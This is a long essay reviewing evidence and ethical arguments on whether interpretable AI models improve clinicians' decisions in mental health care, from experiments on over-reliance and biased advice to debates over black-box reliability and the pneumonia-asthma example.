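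A language model chooses each word by scoring the candidates. In Steerling-8B, each score is the sum of contributions from named concepts, from "unknown" concepts that the model learned on its own, and from a remainder. If the candidate word "exhausted" gets 2.0 points from a concept for poor sleep, 0.7 from unknown concepts and 0.3 from the remainder, its total is 3.0, and a user can see that the sleep concept contributed two-thirds of it. The user can also turn the sleep concept down and see how the output changes, without retraining the model.

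Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. In tests of models of different sizes, adding concepts reduced performance by a roughly constant amount. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and passed more of their output through them. If that continues, interpretability would become more practical as models grow. The evidence comes from the company's own measures, though, and eight billion parameters is small for a language model in 2026.

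A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it appear interpretable even if those concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The design partly addresses this objection because each concept's contribution is a term in the sum, so removing a large one changes the word scores. But the sum comes after many ordinary transformer layers have done most of the computation. Those layers could determine an answer first and then activate whichever concepts produce it. A concept labelled "poor sleep" might also respond to something broader, such as any complaint about health.

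A mental health service could test this on its own messages. If the model recommends urgent assessment and attributes the recommendation to a concept for suicidal thoughts, developers can switch that concept off and run the message again. If the recommendation stays the same, the information must also be reaching the output through other known concepts, the unknown concepts or the remainder.

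## Do clinicians decide better with a model they can understand?

In the invented PHQ-9 example, a clinician noticed that the patient's feeling of failure dated from last year and corrected the score. A readable model makes that possible, but only experiments can show whether real clinicians catch such mistakes. These experiments measure three things: whether clinicians like a model (call it useful), how much they trust it (how often they follow its advice), and whether they make better decisions with it than alone.

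Suppose a clinician working alone is right in 70 of 100 cases and a model is right in 80. If the clinician always follows the model, they get 80 right. To do better, they have to reject some of the 20 wrong recommendations and still accept most of the right ones. Researchers call following wrong recommendations over-reliance. An explanation that makes clinicians trust and follow all recommendations more often can't take them past 80. The case for interpretable models therefore depends on clinicians using what they can see of how the model reached a recommendation to judge whether it is right.

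### Liking a tool is a poor guide to its effect

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* argues that people may be especially prone to over-rely on AI in health decisions, because they expect it to be accurate at analytical tasks such as diagnosis. Psychiatrists don't seem to favor AI, though. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, 83 psychiatrists read notes about a hypothetical patient with depression, along with a summary of each note. Those who believed AI had written the summaries rated them lower than those who believed a psychiatrist had, whether or not the summaries were correct.

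Physicians can also misjudge how much a tool has influenced them. In *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026) asked 22 physicians to choose antidepressants for three invented patients, before and after seeing simulated predictions of remission and side effects. One version of the tool showed only the probabilities. Another ranked the drugs using weights that three senior psychiatrists had fixed, and a third let physicians set the weights themselves with sliders. Physicians rated the sliders most useful, at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the fixed weights and 3.3 for the probabilities alone.

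Both ranked versions came with a chart that broke down each drug's score, so the physicians were responding to control rather than readability. One physician described weighing outcomes as "precisely the clinical work that psychiatrists should be doing".

Across all three versions, physicians reported changing their choice in 33 of 66 cases. The software recorded only 14 changes in the 56 cases with an initial choice to compare. Even if all ten remaining choices had changed, the total would have been 24. Kleinerman and colleagues did not measure whether the new choices were better.

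### Choosing antidepressants with good and bad advice

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) measured usefulness, confidence and accuracy in one experiment with 220 antidepressant prescribers in the United States, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each prescriber chose a drug in 17 scenarios based on five invented patients. Five scenarios had no recommendation, eight had a correct one and four had an incorrect one.

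The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and presented each as the output of a different model, so that nobody could learn how reliable "the model" was. Five experts in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). The score for choosing a drug was its most common rating.

Some recommendations came with no explanation. Others came with a placebo explanation, which was just a statement that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. A third group came with a list of four features of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction, similar to what a SHAP chart might show. The rest came with relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

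Prescribers scored 0.357 on average without a recommendation. With one, they scored:

| Explanation | Correct recommendation | Incorrect recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All types together | 0.384 | 0.299 |

Overall, prescribers scored 0.356 with the tool, almost the same as without it. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have scored 0.667. A correct recommendation raised the average by only 0.027, which could be due to chance, and an incorrect one lowered it by 0.058. The tool made two correct recommendations for every incorrect one, so the gains and losses cancelled out. If prescribers responded the same way to a tool that was right nine times out of ten, their average would still rise only to about 0.376.

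When the advice was incorrect, prescribers were least accurate with the list of patient features. It was the only explanation with which accuracy was significantly lower than without a recommendation. These results don't show that the list did more harm than giving no explanation, because accuracy was 0.262 with the list and 0.298 with no explanation, and the plausible ranges overlap widely. The evidence is stronger that none of the explanations protected prescribers from bad advice.

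A hospital that surveyed its staff about this tool would have learned almost nothing about whether it was helping. Prescribers rated incorrect recommendations only slightly less useful than correct ones, at 3.40 out of 5 against 3.52, and the type of explanation made no significant difference to these ratings. Their confidence in their decisions stayed between 3.62 and 3.67 whether the advice was correct, incorrect or absent.

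Because no model had computed the recommendations, the experiment shows only how clinicians respond to plausible reasons, not faithful ones. It also did not include an interpretable model whose workings prescribers could have checked.

### Is there a correct antidepressant?

McCradden (2021), in *When is accuracy off-target?*, a letter responding to the experiment, takes the result as evidence that explanations don't solve the black-box problem. She wants more research on whether clinicians should see explanations at all. She also suggests that the list of features might be persuasive because it makes the model appear to choose a drug as clinicians do, by combining medical evidence with facts about the patient. The model may have only estimated the risk that the patient will stop taking the drug.

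She also questions the scoring. Patients differ in which side effects they can tolerate, and some can't afford the drug that experts would prefer. She asks whether a clinician who prescribes a cheaper one has chosen incorrectly. The low scores in the experiment are some reason to take her question seriously. Prescribers with a median of ten years' experience averaged 0.357, between a poor choice and a fair one, so either they prescribe badly or five academics from the north-eastern United States are too narrow a standard.

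McCradden thinks accuracy is a better measure for diagnosis, where a patient either has the condition or doesn't. This applies less in psychiatry, because two clinicians who interview the same patient often disagree about whether the patient has major depression.

She proposes that clinicians treat a prediction as information about one thing, such as the risk of stopping treatment, and decide separately what is best for the patient. She suggests that the prescribers who knew most about machine learning may already do this. They chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who knew nothing about the subject, yet they found the tool more useful and felt more confident. But Jacobs and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as familiarity with machine learning rose. Unless the experts' ratings are the wrong standard, these prescribers were ignoring good advice.

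### Orders and flags in a mental health emergency

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested something close to McCradden's proposal. They gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random, so the same emergency could involve a white man for one participant and an African-American man for another.

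Some participants received no AI advice. The rest received advice from a language model, which the researchers had either left unbiased or trained to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The researchers created the bias with only 2,000 short example sentences. The advice came without reasons, either as an order ("you should call for police help") or as a flag that the call carried a risk of violence.

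The table shows clinicians' odds of calling the police for one group of men relative to another. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Advice | African-American men, compared with white men | Muslim men, compared with men whose religion the summary didn't mention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Biased orders | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| Biased flags | 1.12 | 0.79 |

If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean calling them for about 40% of African-American men in the same situations. Biased orders had this effect on people who showed no bias without them. The other participants responded in much the same way as the clinicians, so clinical training gave little protection. Biased flags had no significant effect on either group.

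Flags may be less safe than this suggests. For African-American men, the plausible range for the effect of biased flags is 0.76 to 1.65, which includes the effect of the orders. Flags also weakened the effect of good advice, since the unbiased model's suggestion to call the police raised clinicians' odds of doing so 2.7-fold as an order but only 1.6-fold as a flag. The summaries mentioned race and religion openly, which may have made participants more alert to bias. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that using a name or an accent instead might have revealed participants' own biases.

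Even so, the experiment separates clinicians' independence from their ability to see how the model works, which arguments for interpretability tend to combine. Clinicians kept their independence better when the model left the decision to them, although they could see no more of how it worked.

### Do explanations reveal a biased model?

Clinicians might have rejected the crisis-line model's advice if they had been shown that the model was relying on a man's race. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of disclosure in general medicine with 457 hospital clinicians across 13 American states. The clinicians used case histories and chest X-rays to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing problems. They saw some cases without AI, some with an ordinary model and some with a deliberately biased model. Half the clinicians also saw explanations,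 which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

| AI shown | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians made the right diagnosis 73% of the time without AI, about 62% with the biased model, and about 64% when that model came with explanations. The difference of roughly two points between the last two figures could be due to chance. The plausible effect of explanations ranges from lowering accuracy by three points to raising it by seven.

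The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density when the biased model was responding to patients being over 80. This gave clinicians reason to suspect the model, but most of the harm remained.

This looks like the opposite of Ribeiro and colleagues' result with wolves and huskies, where most students noticed that a classifier was relying on snow. But those students had studied machine learning and were asked to decide whether to trust the classifier, while Jabbour's clinicians were asked to diagnose patients. A highlighted patch of bone also shows only which part of the image the model used, so the clinician has to work out why that part shouldn't matter. A readable model that listed "aged over 80: +3 points" would show its reliance on age more directly,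 though the experiment didn't test one.

Studies that report larger benefits often can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. In *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine* (2026), nine doctors and medical students predicted which of 205 intensive-care patients would need a breathing tube again after its removal. Their accuracy rose from 59.5% with no AI to 73.2% with both predictions and explanations.

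*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment that measured the effect of an AI's predictions separately from the effect of its explanations. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

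Other studies include no bad advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explained advice improved accuracy, but all the advice was correct, so someone who accepted every recommendation without thinking would have scored very well.

### A second opinion on psychosis

van Dee, Kia and colleagues (2025), in *Prognostic predictions in psychosis*, used a real model and real patients' records. Twelve psychiatrists and twelve residents (doctors training in psychiatry) read the baseline records of people with a first episode of psychosis who had taken part in a European drug trial. For each patient, they estimated the chance of remission after ten weeks, first in symptoms and then in everyday functioning. They then saw the prediction of a neural network with 229 features and how certain it was, but not its reasons, and could revise their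 estimates. There were 66 patients, and each doctor assessed 22.

| Share of predictions that were correct | Doctors alone | Doctors after seeing the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remission of symptoms | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| Functional remission | 72% | 72% | 79% |

The doctors changed about a quarter of their predictions, though some changed none and one changed 77%. About as many changes made a prediction worse as made one better, so average accuracy stayed the same.

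For symptoms, the model did no better than chance. Its lead over the doctors on functioning is also less impressive than it looks. Judging from the published rates, only 8 of the 66 patients reached functional remission, so predicting that nobody would reach it would have been right 88% of the time. Averaging sensitivity and specificity corrects for this and gives 0.65 for the doctors and 0.66 for the model.

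The model seemed to do better in the cases that most doctors got wrong, though this could be chance. If the advantage is real, doctors would need to recognize these cases to benefit from it. Van Dee and colleagues looked for characteristics that set these patients apart and found none. They argue that explanations would help psychiatrists decide when to rely on the model. Their search makes that doubtful, because a list of features can't identify the difficult cases if those cases have no distinctive features.

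They also suggest the simpler remedy of averaging the two predictions every time. This would have been right 54% of the time for symptoms and 79% for functioning. It requires no explanation of the model and no judgement about when to trust it, but for functioning it would only have matched the model alone.

### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians are divided on whether they want AI advice. In *Clinicians’ practices and attitudes toward depression assessment* (2026), 43% said they were probably or definitely interested in AI decision support, 33% said they were not and 24% didn't know enough to say. Giving groups different information about the AI made no significant difference to their interest.

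*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) found warmer attitudes among people who had tried an interpretable model. The researchers interviewed five psychologists at the Danish online therapy service while the psychologists used the treatment-prediction model built from the service's records. The model's screen shows each prediction with its uncertainty and the questionnaire scores that count for and against it.

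For one of the four invented patients, the readable model's explanation alerted several psychologists to an answer they had missed. His questionnaire totals were all low, so the psychologists were unsure what to recommend. The model predicted treatment for a specific phobia, mainly because he had answered yes to a question about having one. They could look up that answer in his record, which is a better check than judging whether an explanation sounds plausible. However, one psychologist went back to the phobia answers after seeing only the prediction, so a black-box model might have prompted some of the same rechecking.

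The psychologists liked seeing the uncertainty, and one said that overlapping predictions should go to the team for review. They were less happy with reasons that made no clinical sense. For one patient, a main reason for predicting depression treatment was that the patient hadn't known which treatment to apply for. That may well be a real pattern in the records, but it is of little use to a psychologist.

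The clinicians would let the model send clear cases to an interview, but not diagnose patients or turn anyone away. They wanted to know that it took suicide risk into account, and they wanted evidence that it was valid, which the interviewers hadn't given them. All five missed having the patients' own written words, which the model doesn't receive. One pointed out that a patient might sit through an hour's interview only to be rejected for something already written in the application.

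One psychologist trusted the model more over time "because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", but added that both might be wrong. Agreement is a risky basis for trust because the model learned to reproduce the choices of psychologists at the same service. If those psychologists share a blind spot, the model has probably learned it too. The interviews show what five people thought of one model, but did not measure whether anyone chose treatments better.

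*Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues, 2026) followed a team at a mental health institution in Eindhoven, the Netherlands, that was building a model to predict suicides and suicide attempts among inpatients within a month. The data scientists first wanted to find out whether the institution's records could support accurate predictions, so they chose an XGBoost ensemble, which met their target. Clinicians then told them that accuracy wasn't enough, because they needed to know why a patient's risk was high to trust the result, account for their decisions and plan treatment. The team changed its aim to "Not only: alarm! But also: alarm, for this reason".

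The team planned to meet this aim by adding a dashboard of explanations to the ensemble. Hummel and colleagues don't report that the team tried an interpretable model first, although regressions have come close to ensembles in much larger suicide datasets. Clinicians may also learn less from the dashboard than they hope. One of the model's inputs is the emotional tone of staff members' daily notes, which was more negative for patients who later had a suicide incident. An alarm explained by more negative recent notes would partly repeat clinicians' own worries. It could still help a colleague who hadn't read the notes, but it wouldn't show what to treat.

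Clinicians also influenced how the institution would use the model. The institution's policy requires a suicide-risk questionnaire for every patient at least once a year, but only 22% of patients had a recent one on record. Clinical experts rejected a proposal to give the questionnaire only to patients the model flagged. They suggested instead a reminder for patients whose notes grew more negative and who had no recent questionnaire. The model is not yet in use. Hummel and colleagues learned of the clinicians' views mostly through the development team.

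### The missing trial

Nobody appears to have published a trial that gives some mental health clinicians an interpretable model and others a black-box model, then compares their decisions or their patients' outcomes. The University of Oxford describes PETRUSHKA, its antidepressant tool, as the first clinical prediction tool in mental health to be shown effective. But its trial compared usual care with the whole tool, which is part black box and part interpretable, so it can't show which part kept people on their medication. The decision tree by Mulsant and colleagues would be a natural interpretable model to compare with PETRUSHKA once somebody has validated it.

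Evidence on LLMs comes from settings even less like routine care. A 2026 review, *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, found 14 studies of LLMs supporting clinical decisions. Thirteen used written cases, and the other used a simulated training exercise.

Black-box models can change what clinicians do. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning to Predict Risk* describes an American suicide-risk model called VSAIL, which its developers first trained as a random forest. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 561 patients, in which a pop-up alert from the model led clinicians to assess suicide risk in person more often than an alert that didn't interrupt them. Like the crisis-line experiment, this trial tested how advice appears on the screen. It doesn't show whether the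 extra assessments prevented any suicide attempts.

The study that comes closest to isolating the effect of readability is from outside medicine. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) asked 3,800 members of the public to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression model. Some people could see the model's weights and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups. The model used either two features or eight.

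People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it. They didn't follow its advice more closely, even though it was more accurate than they were. The study also included apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct these errors than people using the black box.

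The likely reason is that the weights distracted people from the apartment. When the researchers added a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. In another experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those shown the weights corrected its errors better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. Clinicians may be harder to distract, because they know far more about patients than most people know about property. But a service could easily take both precautions, by asking clinicians to record their own judgement first and by marking patients who are unlike those in the training data.

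A trial in mental health could borrow this design. One group of clinicians would use an interpretable model with its workings visible, and another would receive the same predictions with the workings hidden, so any difference between them would come from being able to read the model. A third group would use the best available black-box model, and a fourth would have no model. The trial would also need many wrong predictions, because those are the cases where being able to read the model has to help. If a model is wrong for one patient in ten, a clinician who sees 50 patients meets only about five such cases.

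## Must clinicians be able to check a model's reasons?

The main ethical argument for interpretable models doesn't depend on the result of a trial. It starts from the clinician's responsibility for the patient and has five steps:

1. A clinician answers for a decision, even if a model advised it.
2. Answering for a decision requires reasons that someone can check.
3. Post hoc explanations of a black-box model don't supply such reasons.
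4. An interpretable model of similar accuracy is usually available.
5. So services should use the interpretable model.

People dispute nearly all of these steps. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI must be explainable, a term they use for both readable models and post hoc explanations. They found no consensus and no trend over time. They conclude that nothing in the debate makes explainability necessary, provided that a person makes the final decision.

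### Who answers for the decision?

*Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) describes an invented case in which a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department unwell and slightly confused. A triage model rates her risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as low, so staff delay calling a senior doctor. Hours later she goes into septic shock. The model relied heavily on her pulse, which her beta-blocker, a heart drug, had kept low. Staff can tell her what happened, but not why the model gave so little weight to her confusion, and its vendor won't disclose how it works. British professional guidance still holds the clinicians responsible.

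The company's secrecy is part of the problem, but if the model is a deep network, an investigator who obtained it might still not know why it gave little weight to the woman's confusion.

Clinicians are rarely the only people who answer for a decision made with a model's help. In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) argue that clinical AI spreads causal, moral and legal responsibility over many people. In a suicide-prevention programme, for example, a developer chooses what the model predicts, a manager decides how many patients staff can call, and a psychiatrist decides what to do about each patient the model flags. If each assumes that someone else has checked the model, nobody checks it. Bleher and Braun blame such gaps on poor management of shared responsibility and don't think AI makes them inevitable.

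Patients whom the model doesn't flag are a harder case. A team that receives a list of 25 names decides what to do about each one, but it may never discuss the patient ranked 26th. Whoever chose the model and the length of the list is responsible for that patient. They need reasons to trust the model as a whole, which an explanation of one prediction can't give them.

### Lithium and the case for proven reliability

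Suppose a psychiatrist has to justify phoning a patient whom a model flagged. She could cite the factors the model used, such as two recent overdoses. Or she could cite the model's good record with similar patients, without knowing which factors it used. If a good record is enough to justify the call, clinicians can take responsibility for such decisions without an interpretable model.

The philosopher Alex John London defended this kind of answer in 2019, and Blackman and Veerapen treat him as its leading advocate. London argues that the causes of disease are still poorly understood, and that doctors routinely make decisions nobody can fully explain. In his view, careful testing is often a better guide than theory. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed that the theory was false.

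The usual psychiatric example is lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder. John Cade reported in 1949 that it calmed mania, but he had tried it because of theories about uric acid that Belmaker (2025) calls completely false in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* (Sakrajda and Rybakowski, 2025) reports that researchers still can't fully explain how lithium works. Doctors can instead point to trials such as BALANCE, in which 41% of patients on lithium had no new episode, compared with 31% on valproate, another mood stabiliser. This evidence is less settled than people who make this argument assume, since Belmaker also cites a year-long trial in which lithium did no better than placebo on most measures.

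Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar view of medical AI. They apply computational reliabilism, a theory that Durán and Formanek had set out for computer simulations. According to this theory, a doctor can be justified in believing a model's output without following the calculation if the model is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the model and includes tests against known answers, checks that the results don't depend on arbitrary modelling choices, a record of past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

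However, they don't think justified belief is enough to justify action. If a model warns that a premature baby may develop a dangerous infection, one doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms to spare the baby the side effects. Both doctors accept the prediction and put safety first. McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022) likewise argue in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* that even a perfectly reliable model covers only part of what goes into a good decision. A psychiatrist who trusts a suicide-risk score still needs her own reasons for choosing a phone call over a hospital admission, whether or not she can interpret the model.

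### Where the comparison with lithium breaks down

One critic in Blackman and Veerapen's review points out that doctors know why they are prescribing lithium to a particular patient, even though they don't know how it works in the brain. According to Belmaker, the choice depends on factors such as past response, kidney health and whether the patient will keep up with blood tests. A colleague can check each of these. If a black-box model recommended lithium, nobody could explain how the drug works or why this patient should take it.

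Drug trials also differ from most tests of models because they measure whether patients benefit. A randomised trial does this by comparing patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't. Validation shows only that a model's predictions match recorded outcomes, so a model can pass without having helped anyone. A service can test whether using a model helps patients by running a randomised trial, which interpretable models need as much as black-box ones.

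Even good results may not carry over to a new place. A lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, but a model's inputs depend on how each hospital collects them. One model in Blackman and Veerapen's review outperformed expert eye doctors during development, then couldn't grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies this way, and note that the cancer-treatment system Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

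A readable model makes some of these failures predictable. If a score gives two points for a missed appointment and the clinic stops recording missed phone appointments, staff can see that some patients will lose points. With a black box, they may have to wait for the errors to appear. But a readable model can still fail. In Josselyn and colleagues' study, the model that reached an AUC of only 0.65 in a new health system was a regression. Blackman and Veerapen add that a clinician can compare a patient with the people in a model's training data without any explanation of its output. This comparison works for age or ethnicity, but not for a change in record-keeping that nobody thinks to look for.

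In the late 1940s, cardiologists recommended lithium chloride to heart patients as a salt substitute, and a series of deaths from poisoning followed. Psychiatrists could use lithium safely only after Mogens Schou showed that doctors could measure its level in the blood and keep it within a set range. That range is narrow, according to *Lithium, the gold standard drug for bipolar disorder*, so patients still need regular blood tests.

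Clinicians have no equivalent test for whether a risk score is wrong for a particular patient. A service can compare scores with later outcomes, but this is slow when the outcome is rare. At the rates given earlier for REACH VET, a month's 6,800 flags would include only three or four people who died by suicide. And if outreach works, fewer flagged patients attempt suicide, which makes an accurate model look worse than it is.

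### What a clinician could check

Suppose a patient tells her psychiatrist that she has been saving up tablets, and an hour later a model rates her as low risk. If the model is a short scoring system with no item that covers the tablets, the psychiatrist can see that the score leaves them out. If it is a black box that also processes clinical notes, the psychiatrist can't tell whether the low rating takes the disclosure into account.

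The psychiatrist can compare the model's record with her own, so one paper in Blackman and Veerapen's review goes too far in calling this kind of disagreement "rationally irresolvable". But a record describes groups of patients. Holm points out that the rate of a disorder among people with the same features may be a poor guide to an individual patient, who may differ from the others in ways the model doesn't measure.

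Even a readable reason can be hard to verify. McCradden and colleagues compare psychiatry with X-rays. If a model diagnoses a collapsed lung and highlights the shoulder, a doctor can quickly spot the mistake. If the reason given for predicting a high suicide risk is "history of suicidality", nobody can confirm that this history explains the patient's state today. They are writing about post hoc explanations, but a scoring system has the same problem. A psychiatrist can confirm that the history is in the record and that it added three points to the score. She then knows how the model reached its score, but she still has to judge whether the score is right.

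Ibrahim and Hudson want clinicians to be able to state the main features behind an output, the reasoning in medical terms, and the model's known error rates for similar patients. A scoring system shows the features and how they combine. The error rates have to come from testing, whichever kind of model the service uses.

### Clinicians and scanners are opaque too

Psychiatrists can't list everything behind their own judgements either, and a clinician's explanation of a decision may be made up afterwards. Durán and Jongsma cite the argument that AI shouldn't have to meet a higher standard of transparency than doctors do.

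Ibrahim and Hudson reply that people can be questioned about their reasoning. An investigator can ask a doctor what she noticed and why she dismissed it. But this assumes that her answers are accurate, which is the point in dispute. An LLM can also answer questions, and its answers may have little to do with how it reached its prediction.

Scale is a better reason to treat models differently from clinicians. A model's blind spot exposes every patient in the service to risk, while a psychiatrist's affects only some of her own patients, and colleagues with other habits may notice it. But models are easier to test, because a developer can change one fact about a patient and rerun the prediction, which isn't possible with a consultation.

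The objection may justify using a black box where a service would otherwise rely on unaided judgement. But the five-step argument is about choosing between a black box and a readable model that does as well, and the objection gives no reason to prefer the black box in that case.

Durán and Jongsma also point out that doctors take responsibility for MRI scans without fully understanding the machine. Blackman and Veerapen largely share their conclusion but reject this comparison, because the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand the physics. Clinicians can also compare a scan with the patient's anatomy and symptoms, but a risk estimate of 12% on its own gives them nothing to inspect.

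Blackman and Veerapen prefer to compare black boxes with clinical guidelines, since about half of guideline recommendations are based on expert opinion alone. But clinicians can still read a guideline that has little evidence behind it. A psychiatrist can see that it covers adults and that her patient is 15. The comparison shows that doctors often act on weak evidence, which is different from acting on rules they can't see.

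### The model that learned that asthma was protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard example of finding an error by reading a model. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

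A less accurate system, which produced readable rules, learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital using a model that rated them as low risk might have sent them home.

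Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem. Suppose 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. The patients in the test data also received intensive care, so a prediction of 5% looks accurate. Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that learning such patterns raises a model's test score.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same thing. They could have corrected the network for asthma, but they didn't know what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care that made them look safe. They chose logistic regression instead. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

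Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalysed records of 14,199 of these patients using a generalised additive model that also included some pairs of features. The asthma pattern reappeared, and the model also gave a lower risk to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the project had missed in the 1990s. Reading one interpretable model had therefore not revealed every fault that the neural network might share.

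A developer can repair the new model by removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, warns that deleting asthma from the data before training doesn't solve the problem. Related features, such as wheezing, would probably then carry some of the same information.

In a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, London argues instead that the model is wrong only if its purpose is to estimate the risk before treatment. London adds that with fuller data on treatment, even a simple model would learn that asthmatics who don't get intensive care are in danger. Caruana agrees that the purpose matters, and says that an insurer estimating costs would want to keep the asthma pattern. But if nearly all asthmatics go to intensive care, the data contain little evidence of what happens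 to those who don't. Somebody also has to notice that the data don't fit the purpose, and in this project people noticed because they could read a rule.

Psychiatrists may find such errors harder to spot. Doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but psychiatry has fewer facts that are so well established. A surprising pattern may be a real discovery, so a committee could mistakenly "correct" a model that was right. Developers and doctors caught the asthma rule at a project meeting, where they had time to think, but experiments so far provide little evidence that clinicians catch errors by reading a model while treating patients.

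### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Durán and Jongsma agree with Rudin that post hoc explanations don't solve the problem. They argue that if a second algorithm explains the first, users still need a reason to trust the second. But they draw the opposite conclusion to Rudin's, that users should rely on tested reliability instead of transparency. Their argument doesn't apply to a scoring system, because it doesn't involve a second algorithm.

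They also ask whether insisting on interpretable models would defeat the purpose of using AI. In the most careful comparison, interpretable models predicted suicide attempts from health records with an AUC only about 0.01 lower than that of black-box models. The gap may be much larger when the task is to work out what patients mean when they speak or write.

Blackman and Veerapen think that choosing a readable model could always reduce accuracy and could never improve it. Readable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best model of any kind must be at least as good as the best readable one. That is true, but developers never have the best possible model, and a more flexible model can overfit their limited data. In the later pneumonia study, the readable model had the highest AUC, 0.858, compared with 0.849 for a boosted ensemble and 0.846 for a random forest.

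A model can also stay accurate but become too large to read in practice. Caruana and colleagues used the same method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Their model tied with the boosted ensemble at 0.78, but it had more than 4,000 terms. To show that it was understandable, they presented the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. Anyone searching the model for another problem like the asthma one would have had to go through thousands of terms.

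### When the black box finds more people

Sometimes the black box will be better. Suppose a service has 10,000 patients, 100 of whom will attempt suicide in the next three months if nothing changes. Staff have time to phone 500 patients, and the calls prevent one in five of the attempts those patients would otherwise make. The developers have tried hard to build a readable score that matches their black box but failed, and they have tested both on the service's own patients.

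| | Readable score | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 500 | 500 |
| Flagged people who would attempt suicide | 40 | 50 |
| People missed | 60 | 50 |
| Attempts prevented | 8 | 10 |

London's argument favours the black box. Choosing the readable score would mean two more suicide attempts every three months, and anyone who prefers it has to explain what benefit to patients justifies that. Durán and Jongsma would also accept the black box's ranking, but would leave the clinician and patient to decide what happens after the call. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that clinicians will have a prima facie duty to align their judgements with AI that surpasses them. On that view, a nurse who sees nothing worrying about a flagged patient should normally phone anyway.

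Ibrahim and Hudson would put the burden of proof on those who want to use a black box. They accept that a very accurate model may sometimes be worth using despite limited transparency, but they require intelligible reasoning for high-risk triage. This requirement lets patients get an explanation when something goes wrong. The readable score misses 60 people and the black box misses 50, but the service can explain a miss only if it used the readable score, by telling the person which answers kept their total low. Many patients might still prefer the black box. Blackman and Veerapen cite evidence that the public trusts accurate systems more than understandable ones.

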